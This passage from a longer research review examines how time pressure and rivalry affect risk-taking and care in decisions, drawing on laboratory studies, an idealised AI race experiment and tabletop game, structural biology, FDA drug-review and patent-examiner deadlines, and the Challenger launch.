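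*How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2023) combined 213 effects from 83 papers, covering 65,574 respondents. Time pressure reduced risk-taking in 61.5 percent of the effects and increased it in 38.5 percent.

Several features of the experiments help to explain the disagreement:

| Time pressure moves people more towards risk when | Time pressure moves people more towards caution when |
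|---|---|
| researchers compare a time limit with no limit | researchers compare a tight limit with a looser one |
| the limit is objective | the limit is ambiguous |
| people learn the odds from experience | people read a description of the odds |
| the outcomes appear as gains | the outcomes appear as losses |
| researchers measure attitudes to risk | people choose between specific options |

None of these features alone determines whether time pressure makes people take more or less risk. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, a Consumer Researcher summary of the work, suggests reasons for some of them. People may rely more on negative information as a time limit tightens. They tend to overestimate the likelihood of a rare disaster when they read about it instead of learning from experience. Culture also matters, since under time pressure people in countries such as India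 may gamble more to avoid a loss, while Americans may gamble less.

*The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description* (Wegier and Spaniol, 2015) shows how small these effects can be. In one experiment, 40 students made choices such as a guaranteed dollar or a 20 percent chance of four dollars, with time limits based on their own speed in a practice round. Time pressure raised the share of risky choices from 34 to 40 percent for gains, which could easily have been chance, and lowered it from 38 to 32 percent for losses. In a second experiment, with 49 people who learned the odds by trying the gambles, time pressure had no effect on risk-taking. *Tempus Fugit* likewise reports more caution about losses and no change for gains. When a gamble could bring either a gain or a loss, people under time pressure became more eager for gains and more afraid of losses, depending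 on how the experimenters presented it.

Some apparent changes in risk-taking under time pressure may just be mistakes. Suppose a careful person picks the risky option 20 percent of the time. If time pressure makes that person answer one question in five at random, the figure rises to 26 percent, even though their taste for risk hasn't changed. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) warns that researchers often mistake such random choices for risk-seeking. The paper is about cognitive ability, but the warning applies to time pressure too. In two other experiments on repeated choices between gambles, people took more risks under time pressure, and statistical modelling traced this to less consistent choices rather than a systematic change in their taste for risk.

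These findings are hard to apply to a race because both options are risky. The grid company could cause a blackout if it releases early or lose the market if it waits. If time pressure makes its managers more afraid of losses, their decision depends on which loss they have in mind.

### The people who miss the deadline

Random assignment no longer guards against bias if researchers exclude participants who fail to answer in time. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018), in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, investigated who these participants are. They gave 379 people, mostly students in Munich, two sets of 24 choices between gambles. One set allowed ample time, and the other had a limit 20 percent below the typical time people had needed in trials. Participants received the worst possible outcome if their payment depended on a question they had left unanswered.

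Ninety participants missed the limit. When they had enough time, these 90 made better decisions than everyone else. Kocher and colleagues measured quality by expected value, the average amount that a participant's choices would earn. Most of the amounts below are small losses because many of the gambles were unfavourable:

| | Ample time | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 289 who met the limit | −€1.21 | −€1.22 |
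| 90 who missed it | −€1.08 | −€2.29 |

Time pressure barely affected the people who kept to the limit. Almost all the harm was to the careful ones, who spent too long on the early questions and then had to rush or skip the later ones. They still did better than the others on the early questions that everybody answered. Much of their loss came from the penalty for unanswered questions, which is harsher than the penalty for missing many real deadlines.

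A researcher who excluded the 90 participants who missed the time limit would have concluded that time pressure does almost no harm. The exclusion could also create a false finding about risk. With everyone included, participants chose a prominent gain in 57 percent of choices when they had ample time and 58 percent under the limit. Among those who met the limit, the figure was 61 percent. Comparing that group with everyone who had ample time would suggest that time pressure makes people chase gains, but the difference comes from excluding those who missed the limit.

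Kocher and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory choose jobs that suit them. That could reduce the harm from time pressure in fast-moving companies if their staff cope well with deadlines. It could also leave a company short of people who check things thoroughly, because they look like poor performers in a race.

### Groups in a hurry

Groups make most large technology decisions, and they can miss a fact that only one member knows. A simple model by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus shows why. If each of four people has a 50 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 94 percent of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 50 percent. If a shorter meeting lowers each person's chance to 20 percent, the figures fall to 59 and 20 percent. The widely known fact goes from being about twice as likely to come up as the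 other fact to about three times as likely.

Janice Kelly and Steven Karau argue that time pressure narrows a group's discussion to whatever seems most important for finishing the task. In one of their experiments, small groups chose which of two cholesterol drugs a company should market. Time pressure could improve or worsen the decision, depending largely on what the members had favoured before they met. A group that already favours the better option loses little by cutting the discussion short.

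Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund attributed a similar effect in individuals to the wish for closure, meaning a definite answer in place of uncertainty. In their 1983 experiments, people under time pressure relied more on the first information they received, on ethnic stereotypes and on arbitrary starting numbers. These effects were weaker when people expected to have to justify their judgments. In later work with Donna Webster, Kruglanski found that members of scout groups thought worse of a dissenter who spoke up close to the deadline than of one who spoke up early. An engineer who finds a fault in the last week may face the same reaction, even with strong evidence.

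Carsten De Dreu found something similar in negotiations. Negotiators under high time pressure relied more on stereotypes of the other side and were less likely to give up the mistaken belief that one side could gain only at the other's expense. As a result, they reached worse agreements. This could matter when rivals have a few days to agree on a shared limit, since each side must notice that some terms would benefit both.

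### When fast decisions are good ones

Some people decide well in very little time. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about how they had made 156 decisions at fires. In roughly four out of five cases, the commanders did not compare options. They recognized the situation as a familiar type, thought of an action that usually works, and imagined carrying it out to see whether anything would go wrong. If they saw a problem, they adjusted the plan or moved on to another.

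Interviews about remembered fires are weak evidence of how good the decisions were, so Klein and his colleagues also studied chess, where other experts can rate each move. Having a few seconds per move instead of a couple of minutes made strong players' moves only slightly worse, but it hurt the quality of weaker players' moves more.

In 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist far more sceptical of expert intuition, agreed on when to trust it. The setting must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have practised for a long time with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and chess largely meet both conditions.

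Decisions to release a new technology usually meet neither condition. Few people have made the decision often, each system differs from the last, and a fault may take months to appear. The feedback can also mislead. If 10 percent of untested systems have a serious fault, as in the grid example, a manager who skips testing on five systems has a 59 percent chance of never releasing a faulty one. That manager could sincerely believe the tests were unnecessary. An experienced engineer's quick judgment is more trustworthy on a part of the problem that comes up often, such as whether a familiar component is overheating.

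### From seconds to weeks

Nearly all the experimental evidence comes from decisions that take seconds or minutes. *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes that researchers typically use the drift-diffusion model for very fast two-way choices, and the paper's example of a slower task takes several seconds. The model's error rates of 12 and 27 percent therefore don't predict how often people will make errors in decisions about a power grid.

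The trade-off between speed and accuracy is the result most likely to carry over to companies, because it follows from collecting noisy evidence and doesn't depend on how quickly people think. A company's evidence comes from test runs instead of moving dots, but it also builds up gradually, and stopping early leaves more room for error. How far the deadline falls short of the time needed probably matters more than its absolute length. Kocher and colleagues cut the typical time by only 20 percent, and almost a quarter of participants ran out of time. A company that allows three weeks for three months of tests cuts it by more than 75 percent.

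Effects that depend on the limits of attention are less likely to last for weeks, because people can return to a report they skimmed, recover from a first impression or bring in help. In *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, Tait (1986) tested the well-known theory that people handle information more carefully under moderate stress than under low or high stress. Executives from 263 medium-size manufacturers filled in questionnaires about real decisions to open or expand plants. Tait found very limited support for the theory. Only one of her four measures of care, the number of alternatives considered, showed the expected pattern, and only weakly. She studied stress in general and relied on the executives' descriptions of their own behaviour, so the study doesn't rule out harm from deadlines.

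Prolonged deadline pressure can also do harm that a 75-minute laboratory session would miss. Maule and Summers note that brief periods of hard work tend to make people feel energetic, while long ones tire them. A team that works late to meet a deadline can keep running its tests for a while, but may run them less carefully as people tire.

A decision that takes months may end in a meeting of a few hours, as when engineers discussed the Challenger launch by teleconference the night before. The experiments on groups apply more directly to such a meeting, where people have to weigh new information and answer objections before it ends. But researchers set the time limits in these experiments, and nobody risked losing a market or a war to a competitor by asking for another day.

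## What experiments show about racing a rival

*Rivals in the dark* (Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues, 2014) introduced the competitive sampling game, in which two players explore the same pair of gambles by drawing sample outcomes from each. The first to stop drawing picks a gamble and the other player gets the one that is left, so a player who keeps sampling risks losing the better option. People who explored alone drew a median of 18 samples, compared with 1 for people who faced a rival.

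The players who stopped first still got the better gamble 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for blind guessing. Frey (2020), in *Decisions from experience*, asked whether such short searches also work when the outcomes that matter most are rare. In some of his problems, the gamble that looked slightly better on most draws occasionally produced a very large loss. His 277 participants drew an average of 14 samples when alone and 4 when they had a rival. Competition shortened their search just as much in the problems where a short search was dangerous, and it made their choices worse overall.

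Suppose one of two gambles has a terrible outcome 10 percent of the time. Someone who draws 14 samples, seven from each gamble, has a 52 percent chance of seeing that outcome at least once. With four samples, two from each, the chance is 19 percent.

Stopping early may still have been sensible, since Frey points out that short searches can be efficient under competition once the costs of searching are included. The grid company faced the same trade-off when it weighed three more months of tests against the chance that a rival would beat it.

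### When competition leads to more checking

Competition doesn't always make people check less. In *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024) had 400 students guess whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green. Each student could turn over 100 cards per block of guesses, using between 5 and 15 for each guess. Turning over five cards gives a 71 percent chance of being right, and turning over all 15 makes the answer certain. Students gained a point for each right guess and lost one for each wrong guess. Some earned $1.50 per point whatever the others did. The rest competed in groups of five, where the top scorer earned $2.50 per point and the bottom scorer 50 cents.

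Among students who learned nothing about the others, those in competition made about one guess fewer per block than those who weren't, so they had more evidence for each guess, though that difference could be chance. When students could see the others' scores or methods, those in competition instead made about one guess more. This reversal is statistically solid, but one guess in about thirteen means only around half a card less evidence per guess. The reversal fits the finding in Armstrong and colleagues' model that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous.

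Checking less made sense in this task. Turning over five cards each time gives the highest expected score, because the extra guesses are worth more than the lost accuracy. That trade-off would not suit an employer who wanted reliable forecasts.

Luck also affected how much evidence the students gathered. They gathered less in the second block if they had scored higher in the first than their method would produce on average.

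### Do people who are behind take more risk?

Someone who is ten points behind with one round left gains nothing from a guaranteed five points. A 20 percent chance of fifteen points is worth only three points on average, but it is the only way to win. Economists therefore expect people who are behind to gamble and leaders to protect their lead.

Players in laboratory tournaments often take risks when they are behind. In one tournament with feedback partway through, players who were behind took the long shot 74 percent of the time when it was the better choice in theory. When the safe option was better in theory, 95 percent of players took it. Most of the risk-taking was therefore a reasonable response to the rules.

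Other results are harder to explain by the rules alone. Financial professionals in an investment experiment took more risk when shown an anonymous ranking, even though their rank didn't affect their pay. Brookins and colleagues also describe a tournament in which the best strategy was to take no risk. People took more risk when there were more contestants, and when they had heard how much the last winner earned.

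Leaders may be less cautious than they seem. In a portfolio experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler, which Brookins and colleagues summarize, people who were behind moved towards assets with a small chance of a large gain, while leaders moved towards assets with a small chance of a large loss. An option that usually works but occasionally fails badly is a good way to hold a lead, even when it is a poor choice for the task itself, such as running a power grid.

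Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Genakos and Pagliero, in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied professionals competing for large rewards and found that those just behind the leaders took more risk than either the leaders or those far behind. However, researchers studying a two-stage tournament between professional teams couldn't confirm the prediction that trailing teams would take more risk.

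### A race between two technology companies

Only the contestants' own money was at stake in these tournaments, and none was about developing a technology. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han come closer to the subject in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each to play a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

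In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moved a player's company one step forward, and an Unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately. Players got 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

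The more often a player chose Unsafe, the higher the risk of a setback that would wipe out their earnings from the race. The risk was the share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a 60 percent cap, someone who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

These rules reward even a tiny lead. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent cap against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe ties and gets 59 units. Choosing Unsafe once wins the race at a 10 percent risk and yields about 99 units on average, while choosing Unsafe every round yields only about 12.

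Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses. They expected people to choose Safe more often with a 90 percent cap than with a 60 percent cap, and attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. But participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe moves.

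After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a 10 percent cap, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, more often than the group with a 60 percent cap. The difference is statistically significant when participants' averages are compared directly, but not in the regressions. The cap may not explain the whole difference, because the groups took part at different times and differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69 percent of participants with the 10 percent cap and 23 percent of those with the 60 percent cap.

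The paper's main claims come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they had not committed beforehand to testing. The table shows how three features of the race changed the odds of an Unsafe move. A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no association, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

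| | Full regression | Full regression, also using the player's first move | Preregistered type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's last move was Unsafe | +90% (p = 0.001) | +83% (p = 0.002) | +33% (p = 0.057) |
| The player is one step further ahead | −21% (p = 0.113) | −26% (p = 0.048) | −25% (p = 0.064) |
| The player's own last move was Unsafe | −16% (not significant) | −18% (not significant) | −46% (p < 0.001) |

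The rival's last move is the most robust predictor in the main regressions. A 90 percent rise in the odds would take a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 percent to about 65 percent. The association is weaker in the last column, where the model accounts for each pair's general level of Unsafe play. Two players who both like Unsafe moves will often match each other without either one reacting. But a pair's general level may itself come from reactions in earlier rounds, so the smaller figure isn't necessarily the right one.

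People who chose Unsafe on their first move were also more likely to choose it later, though this association was not statistically significant in the full regression.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Race position is significant in only one of the two full regressions, and even that estimate applies only after both players have chosen Safe. If the player has just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, a bigger lead is instead associated with more Unsafe moves. The effect is also modest. One Unsafe move by a rival puts a Safe player half a step behind, which is associated with about 16 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe.

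A player who is behind may choose an Unsafe move for reasons other than fear. Losers can't suffer a setback in this game, so a player who expects to lose can collect the higher payments at no risk.

The experiment offers some evidence that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations it found as causes, since each move depends on everything that happened before it. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one.

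### Playing out an AI race around a table

Tabletop exercises are less controlled than experiments but offer a richer setting. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments, such as the United States and China, or as companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to build "radically transformative AI". They can make treaties, steal secrets and go to war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. An independent interviewer asked the three lead facilitators what they had learned.

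In the reported games, company players usually fell into a race. They stressed safety to the government players while often neglecting it in their own plans. Companies tended to side with their home governments, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft of AI models or the methods behind them was one of the most common events. Governments usually had to impose cooperation, and players often cheated on agreements to slow down. Games that ended well almost always involved coordination between competitors.

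In role-plays, several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. In many formal models, the first to arrive wins the prize and the loser can't respond by attacking. Role-plays can therefore help the people who build these models notice moves they left out.

The game is much weaker evidence about how often those moves would happen. No comparison group played the same game without a race, so nobody can tell how much of the behaviour came from competition and how much from the rules. The facilitators describe what "often" or "generally" happened without giving counts, and they were recalling up to four years of games they had helped design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that one purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an account of an earlier version, also lists education and raising awareness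 among its aims. Players who come to learn about the dangers of a race may be more inclined to act one out.

The games also averaged less than five hours each, although they could cover several years, including American elections. Players who neglected safety may have been responding to their rivals or to the limited playing time. A randomized version could help separate these explanations by giving some groups more time for each turn and keeping everything else the same.

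### The experiment nobody seems to have run

An experiment has to vary both the presence of a rival and the length of the deadline to separate their effects. Some laboratory auctions nearly do this. As the price rose, bidders with a fast clock bid higher than those with a slow one, but only when their opponents were people rather than computers. However, the bidders always had competitors, and they had no evidence to gather before deciding.

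Shurchkov (2012), in *Under Pressure*, studied competition and time limits in maths and verbal tasks. In the verbal competition, women used extra time to improve their work and got a smaller share of it wrong, while men used it to do more work and got a larger share wrong. The study had only 212 participants, and they weren't deciding whether a product was safe. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people who get more time will automatically spend it on checking.

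In a more direct experiment, people could test a product for hidden faults and decide when to release it. Only half would have a rival who might release first. Within each half, some would have a short time limit and others ample time. Researchers would count the tests each person ran and compare the release decision with the evidence available.

If a rival does harm only by shortening the time available, people with the same short limit should test equally well whether or not they have a rival, and a longer limit would help both groups. If people with a rival release too early even when they have ample time and nothing to gain by hurrying, a later deadline won't be enough. They would need a reason to stop watching the rival, or a rule against releasing before the tests are finished.

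## What field data on deadlines and rivalry show

Structural biology provides a rough version of half of this experiment, the comparison between people with rivals and people without. Most scientists in the field race to publish first, but some work on similar problems with much less reason to race, and a public archive includes quality scores for everyone's results. In *Race to the Bottom*, since published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Hill and Stein (2024) used the archive to measure how rivalry affects speed and quality.

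### When to stop working and publish

Hill and Stein begin with a model of two scientists who may be working on the same problem. Each first puts money and effort into starting the project, and putting in more makes it more likely to get started. A scientist who gets started then chooses how long to work before publishing. Extra time improves the result, with diminishing returns, but gives the other scientist more chance to publish first and take most of the credit. Neither knows whether or when the other has started.

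The best time to stop comes when a little more work would improve the result by the same percentage as it would cost in delay and lost credit. If both scientists reason this way, the model implies that

Q′/Q = r + g(w − l) / (2ΔE).

Q is the quality of the result, Q′ is how fast that quality is improving, and r is the rate at which the scientist discounts later rewards. The chance that a rival is also at work is g. The shares of credit for coming first and second are w and l, so the scientist's expected share is E = w(1 − g/2) + lg/2. Δ is the longest gap the scientist thinks possible between the two starting dates.

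This condition does not include the project's importance. Scientists rush an important project only because it attracts more of them, which raises g. Hill and Stein therefore predict that scientists will rush most on the questions their field considers most important.

Some invented numbers show how much the rewards matter. Suppose quality after m years of work is 1 − e^(−m), the rivals start within a year of each other, and r is 10 percent a year:

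| Chance that a rival is at work | Second place gets 80% of the winner's credit | Second place gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 years, 91% of possible quality | 2.4 years, 91% |
| 50% | 2.0 years, 87% | 1.2 years, 70% |
| 100% | 1.7 years, 83% | 0.6 years, 48% |

Real scientific races look more like the middle column. In *Scooped!*, an earlier paper on the same field, Hill and Stein compared teams that narrowly won a race with teams that narrowly lost. The losers were about 2.5 percent less likely to publish and 18 percent less likely to appear in a leading journal, and they received about 20 percent fewer citations. The structural biologists they surveyed expected larger penalties. Scientists decide when to publish based on the penalty they expect, so overestimating it could make them hurry more than the real rewards justify.

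### How the archive measures quality

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shape of large molecules, mostly proteins. They usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire x-rays at it, and build a model of the atoms that fits the pattern the x-rays make. Growing a better crystal and refining the model take time. Almost all journals and funders require scientists to deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank.

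The archive calculates or independently checks several measures of quality, and Hill and Stein combined three that don't depend on how interesting anyone finds the protein. Resolution is the smallest distance that the x-ray data can distinguish, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). At 1.5 ångströms a scientist can make out individual atoms, but at 4 only the protein's broad features are reliable. R-free measures how badly the model fits the tenth of the data that the scientist set aside while building it. The third measure counts parts of the protein chain bent at angles that rarely occur in nature, which usually indicate mistakes.

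Hill and Stein also needed to estimate how promising each project looked before anyone started it. They predicted how often other scientists would cite the resulting paper in its first three years, using only facts available in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. These facts explained about 18 percent of the variation in papers' citation rankings, which makes the prediction loose but good enough to sort thousands of projects.

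Their main sample contains 20,435 proteins, each represented by its first released structure. They counted a race when a second team had deposited a nearly identical structure before the first team's became public. They measured speed as the time between the x-ray session and the deposit.

They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of promise with projects at the 10th. About 6 percent of the less promising projects involved a race, and the rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for the more promising ones. Scientists finished the more promising projects about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

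The quality gap doesn't seem to arise mainly because promising proteins are harder to solve. Controlling for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only a tenth. The gap also doesn't seem to arise because careless scientists are drawn to glamorous projects, since it was similar when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist. The difference in speed, however, was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

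### Scientists with less reason to race

The best evidence that rivalry causes the gap comes from structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups whose job is to solve a wide variety of proteins so that later ones are easier to solve. Only 19 percent of their structures in the sample led to a published paper, compared with 83 percent of other researchers' structures.

The consortia's work is about as good as other scientists' on the least promising proteins, but its quality falls less as the proteins become more promising. If quality fell only because promising proteins are harder, the decline should be the same in both groups. The other scientists also spend less time on promising proteins, while the consortia spend slightly more.

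Hill and Stein subtracted the consortia's pattern from everyone else's to remove the effect of difficulty. They also ran a simpler comparison between human proteins and those of other organisms. Human proteins attract more races but are, if anything, slightly less complex:

| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Promising and unpromising proteins | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
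| The same, after subtracting the consortia's pattern | More than 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
| Human and other proteins | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |

The 0.4 figure could be too low, because the consortia do publish some papers and may care a little about being first. It could also be too high, because the consortia chose their own proteins. If they picked the easier ones among the promising candidates, the subtraction would not fully remove the effect of difficulty. Still, the three comparisons have different weaknesses, and their results agree in direction.

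This is good evidence for two parts of the three-part argument about competitive deadlines: that rivals bring dates forward and that the work suffers. The evidence on the third part, deliberation, is less direct. The measured time includes writing the paper but leaves out growing the crystal, which is often the longest step and has a large effect on resolution. Some of the lost quality may therefore come from hurried work before the measured period began. Total time is also a poor measure of care, because the consortia finished more than a year sooner on average without lower quality, largely because they usually had no paper to write.

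### Who pays for a rushed result

A low-resolution structure may be enough to explain what a protein does, but designing a drug around the protein takes more detail. Under one published rule of thumb, the structure should have a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better and an R-free of 0.25 or better. Among structures from outside the consortia, about 35 percent miss the resolution standard and 45 percent miss the R-free standard.

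Hill and Stein found that later scientists recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, judging by the best structure anyone eventually deposited for each protein. But a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment, at about $100,000 each, and arrives 3.1 years later on average. In their 2024 manuscript, Hill and Stein estimated the total cost since 1971 at between $1.9 billion and $5.5 billion. They widened the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in the published version (2025). Much of the range reflects uncertainty about which repeat deposits were attempts to improve a rushed structure.

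As with the grid company, rushing may well have been the best choice for the scientists, but other people paid for the second experiment.

In the field's early days, scientists had an informal way of avoiding this. A scientist who had grown a crystal would announce it, and others usually left that protein alone, so the scientist could finish the work without fear of being beaten. In Hill and Stein's model, the crystal stage is an ideal point to end a race, because getting a crystal is uncertain and benefits from several attempts, while the later work mainly needs time. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce.

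Other sciences lack an archive like this, so it is hard to know how well the results apply to them. Hill and Stein surveyed nearly 100,000 scientists in ten fields and got complete answers from 7,882, fewer than one in twelve. Cell biologists, immunologists and biochemists reported about as much competition and corner-cutting by their peers as structural biologists did. However, people who resent a hasty rival may have been more likely to respond.

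### Drug reviews and the calendar

Researchers can also use government deadlines to study what happens to a decision once a date has been set. These deadlines provide no evidence about whether rivals make people hurry, because a drug regulator isn't trying to beat another regulator.

Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no fixed time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let it collect fees from drug companies, which paid for more reviewers, in exchange for meeting deadlines on about nine in ten applications. The limit was six months for urgent drugs and twelve for most others, reduced to ten in 1997. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing the fees. (An agency can also save time by handing checks to the companies it regulates, as the US aviation regulator does with aircraft certification.)

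Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals since 1950. Approvals bunched just before the deadline, and the bunching moved when the deadline moved, which would be hard to explain if the deadline had no effect. For ordinary drugs still under review in the tenth month, the estimated approval rate was about 19 times as high under the ten-month limit as under the twelve-month limit. For those still under review in the twelfth month, it was a third as high under the ten-month limit as under the twelve-month limit.

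Their data include only drugs that the agency eventually approved, so they can't show whether reviewers with too little time also responded cautiously, by rejecting more drugs or sending more back for further work.

The evidence on safety has been more disputed. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that 14 percent of 97 drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of 216 others. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market or a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter conceded that he and his colleagues had missed four or five warnings, but said that many were also missing from the agency's own records.

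In the corrected data, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had problems, compared with 5 percent of the 226 drugs in the other group, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The gap remained about ten percentage points, but the ratio fell from nearly five to three. These percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few more corrections could change the comparison noticeably.

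In a 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs approved after the deadlines began. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Both estimates are statistically significant but very imprecise. The 95 percent ranges, calculated from the standard errors, run from about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

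These drugs may have been riskier to begin with. Reviewers could approve the straightforward drugs early and argue about the doubtful ones until time ran out, in which case the deadline would only show which drugs were difficult. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the urgency of the review, the company's experience and the number of similar drugs that already existed. Their comparison group also includes drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably the hardest of all. But reviewers know a lot about a drug that these variables don't include.

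In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the 2012 result, reporting that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and adding variables, they found that the link between time limits and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had also challenged the 2008 paper, was defending his own agency's record, much as Carpenter was defending his own work. The bunching of approvals is well supported, but the harm to safety is still in dispute.

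### Which discussions get cut short

If deadlines do make drugs less safe, Carpenter and colleagues suspected that reviewers leave out work in the final stage, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff said they had too little time to review and debate applications. The inspector general also worried that the agency was rushing to finish labels at the end of reviews.

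Carpenter and colleagues then looked at drugs approved between 1986 and 2006. Those reviewed under deadlines were significantly less likely to go before an advisory committee than those reviewed without deadlines. Within the deadline years, drugs approved just before the deadline also seemed less likely to go before a committee, but that result was significant in only one of two models.

Advisory committees discuss a drug's label as well as voting on the drug. In a sample of 26 meetings on new drugs in 2008, every committee discussed the label, and only two did so briefly. A drug that skips the committee may therefore reach doctors with a vaguer account of its dangers, even if approving it was right.

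Carpenter and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they didn't test whether skipped meetings caused the later safety problems. The agency may also have stopped calling committees for drugs that raised no difficult questions, which would be sensible. A fast review can still include a public meeting of outside experts, as the review of the first Covid-19 vaccines did.

Deadlines also brought drugs to patients sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the benefits could outweigh any harm, which they didn't try to calculate.

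### Holidays and promotions

Calendar deadlines make a better test because they have nothing to do with the drug. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li (2021) found that drug regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, even without a quota to meet. Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of harm, including hospitalizations and deaths, and the pattern was strongest for those reviewed most quickly. The researchers think that officials like to finish pending work before a break.

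A holiday falls at a different point in each drug's review, so difficult drugs are less likely to pile up just before it. Riskier drugs are therefore a less convincing explanation here than for the FDA's official deadlines, but still a possible one, because companies can time their applications. Reports of harm also depend on how many people take a drug and how closely their doctors watch them.

Patent examiners provide more direct evidence on the effect of time limits. An examiner at the US patent office has about 19 hours on average to decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. Each promotion reduces that time by roughly 10 to 15 percent, because experienced examiners are expected to work faster. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners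 through successive promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more patents, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

Experience builds up gradually, so it can't easily explain a change that arrives with a promotion. Promotions also bring other changes, such as senior examiners' new authority to approve their own decisions, and researchers have to separate these from the effect of having less time. Even so, this is the clearest field evidence that less time reduces deliberation and that worse decisions follow.

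American patent examiners also bear the burden of proof, so they must grant a patent unless they can make a case against it. Making that case requires searching through earlier inventions, and an examiner who runs out of time before finding one that would justify refusal must grant the patent.

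## The Challenger launch decision

The engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 had one evening to show that it was unsafe. Their burden of proof was much like that of an American patent examiner, who has to show why an application should be refused. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January, and all seven people aboard died. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate the accident.

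### Why the shuttle had to fly so often

NASA had promised a vehicle that would make spaceflight routine and cheap. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* explains that NASA put heavy emphasis on the schedule because more flights a year meant lower costs. The shuttle's design made low costs harder to achieve. A fully reusable version would have cost $10 billion to $13 billion to develop. In 1972, NASA chose one that it expected to cost $6.2 billion, and according to the commission, the agency accepted higher running costs in return.

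NASA originally planned up to 60 launches a year, according to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. By 1985 it had lowered its target to 24 a year, to be reached by 1990. NASA managed nine flights in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986.

NASA also needed customers, who could launch their satellites on Europe's Ariane rocket instead of the shuttle. It usually let them change their launch dates and never charged the penalties it was entitled to. When one satellite's owner asked for a later date, NASA had to rearrange the cargo on four flights.

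The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) blames pressure to turn a research agency into a "quasicompetitive business operation", which put productivity ahead of safety. The committee accepted that Congress and the White House had contributed by expecting a reliable schedule and internationally competitive prices.

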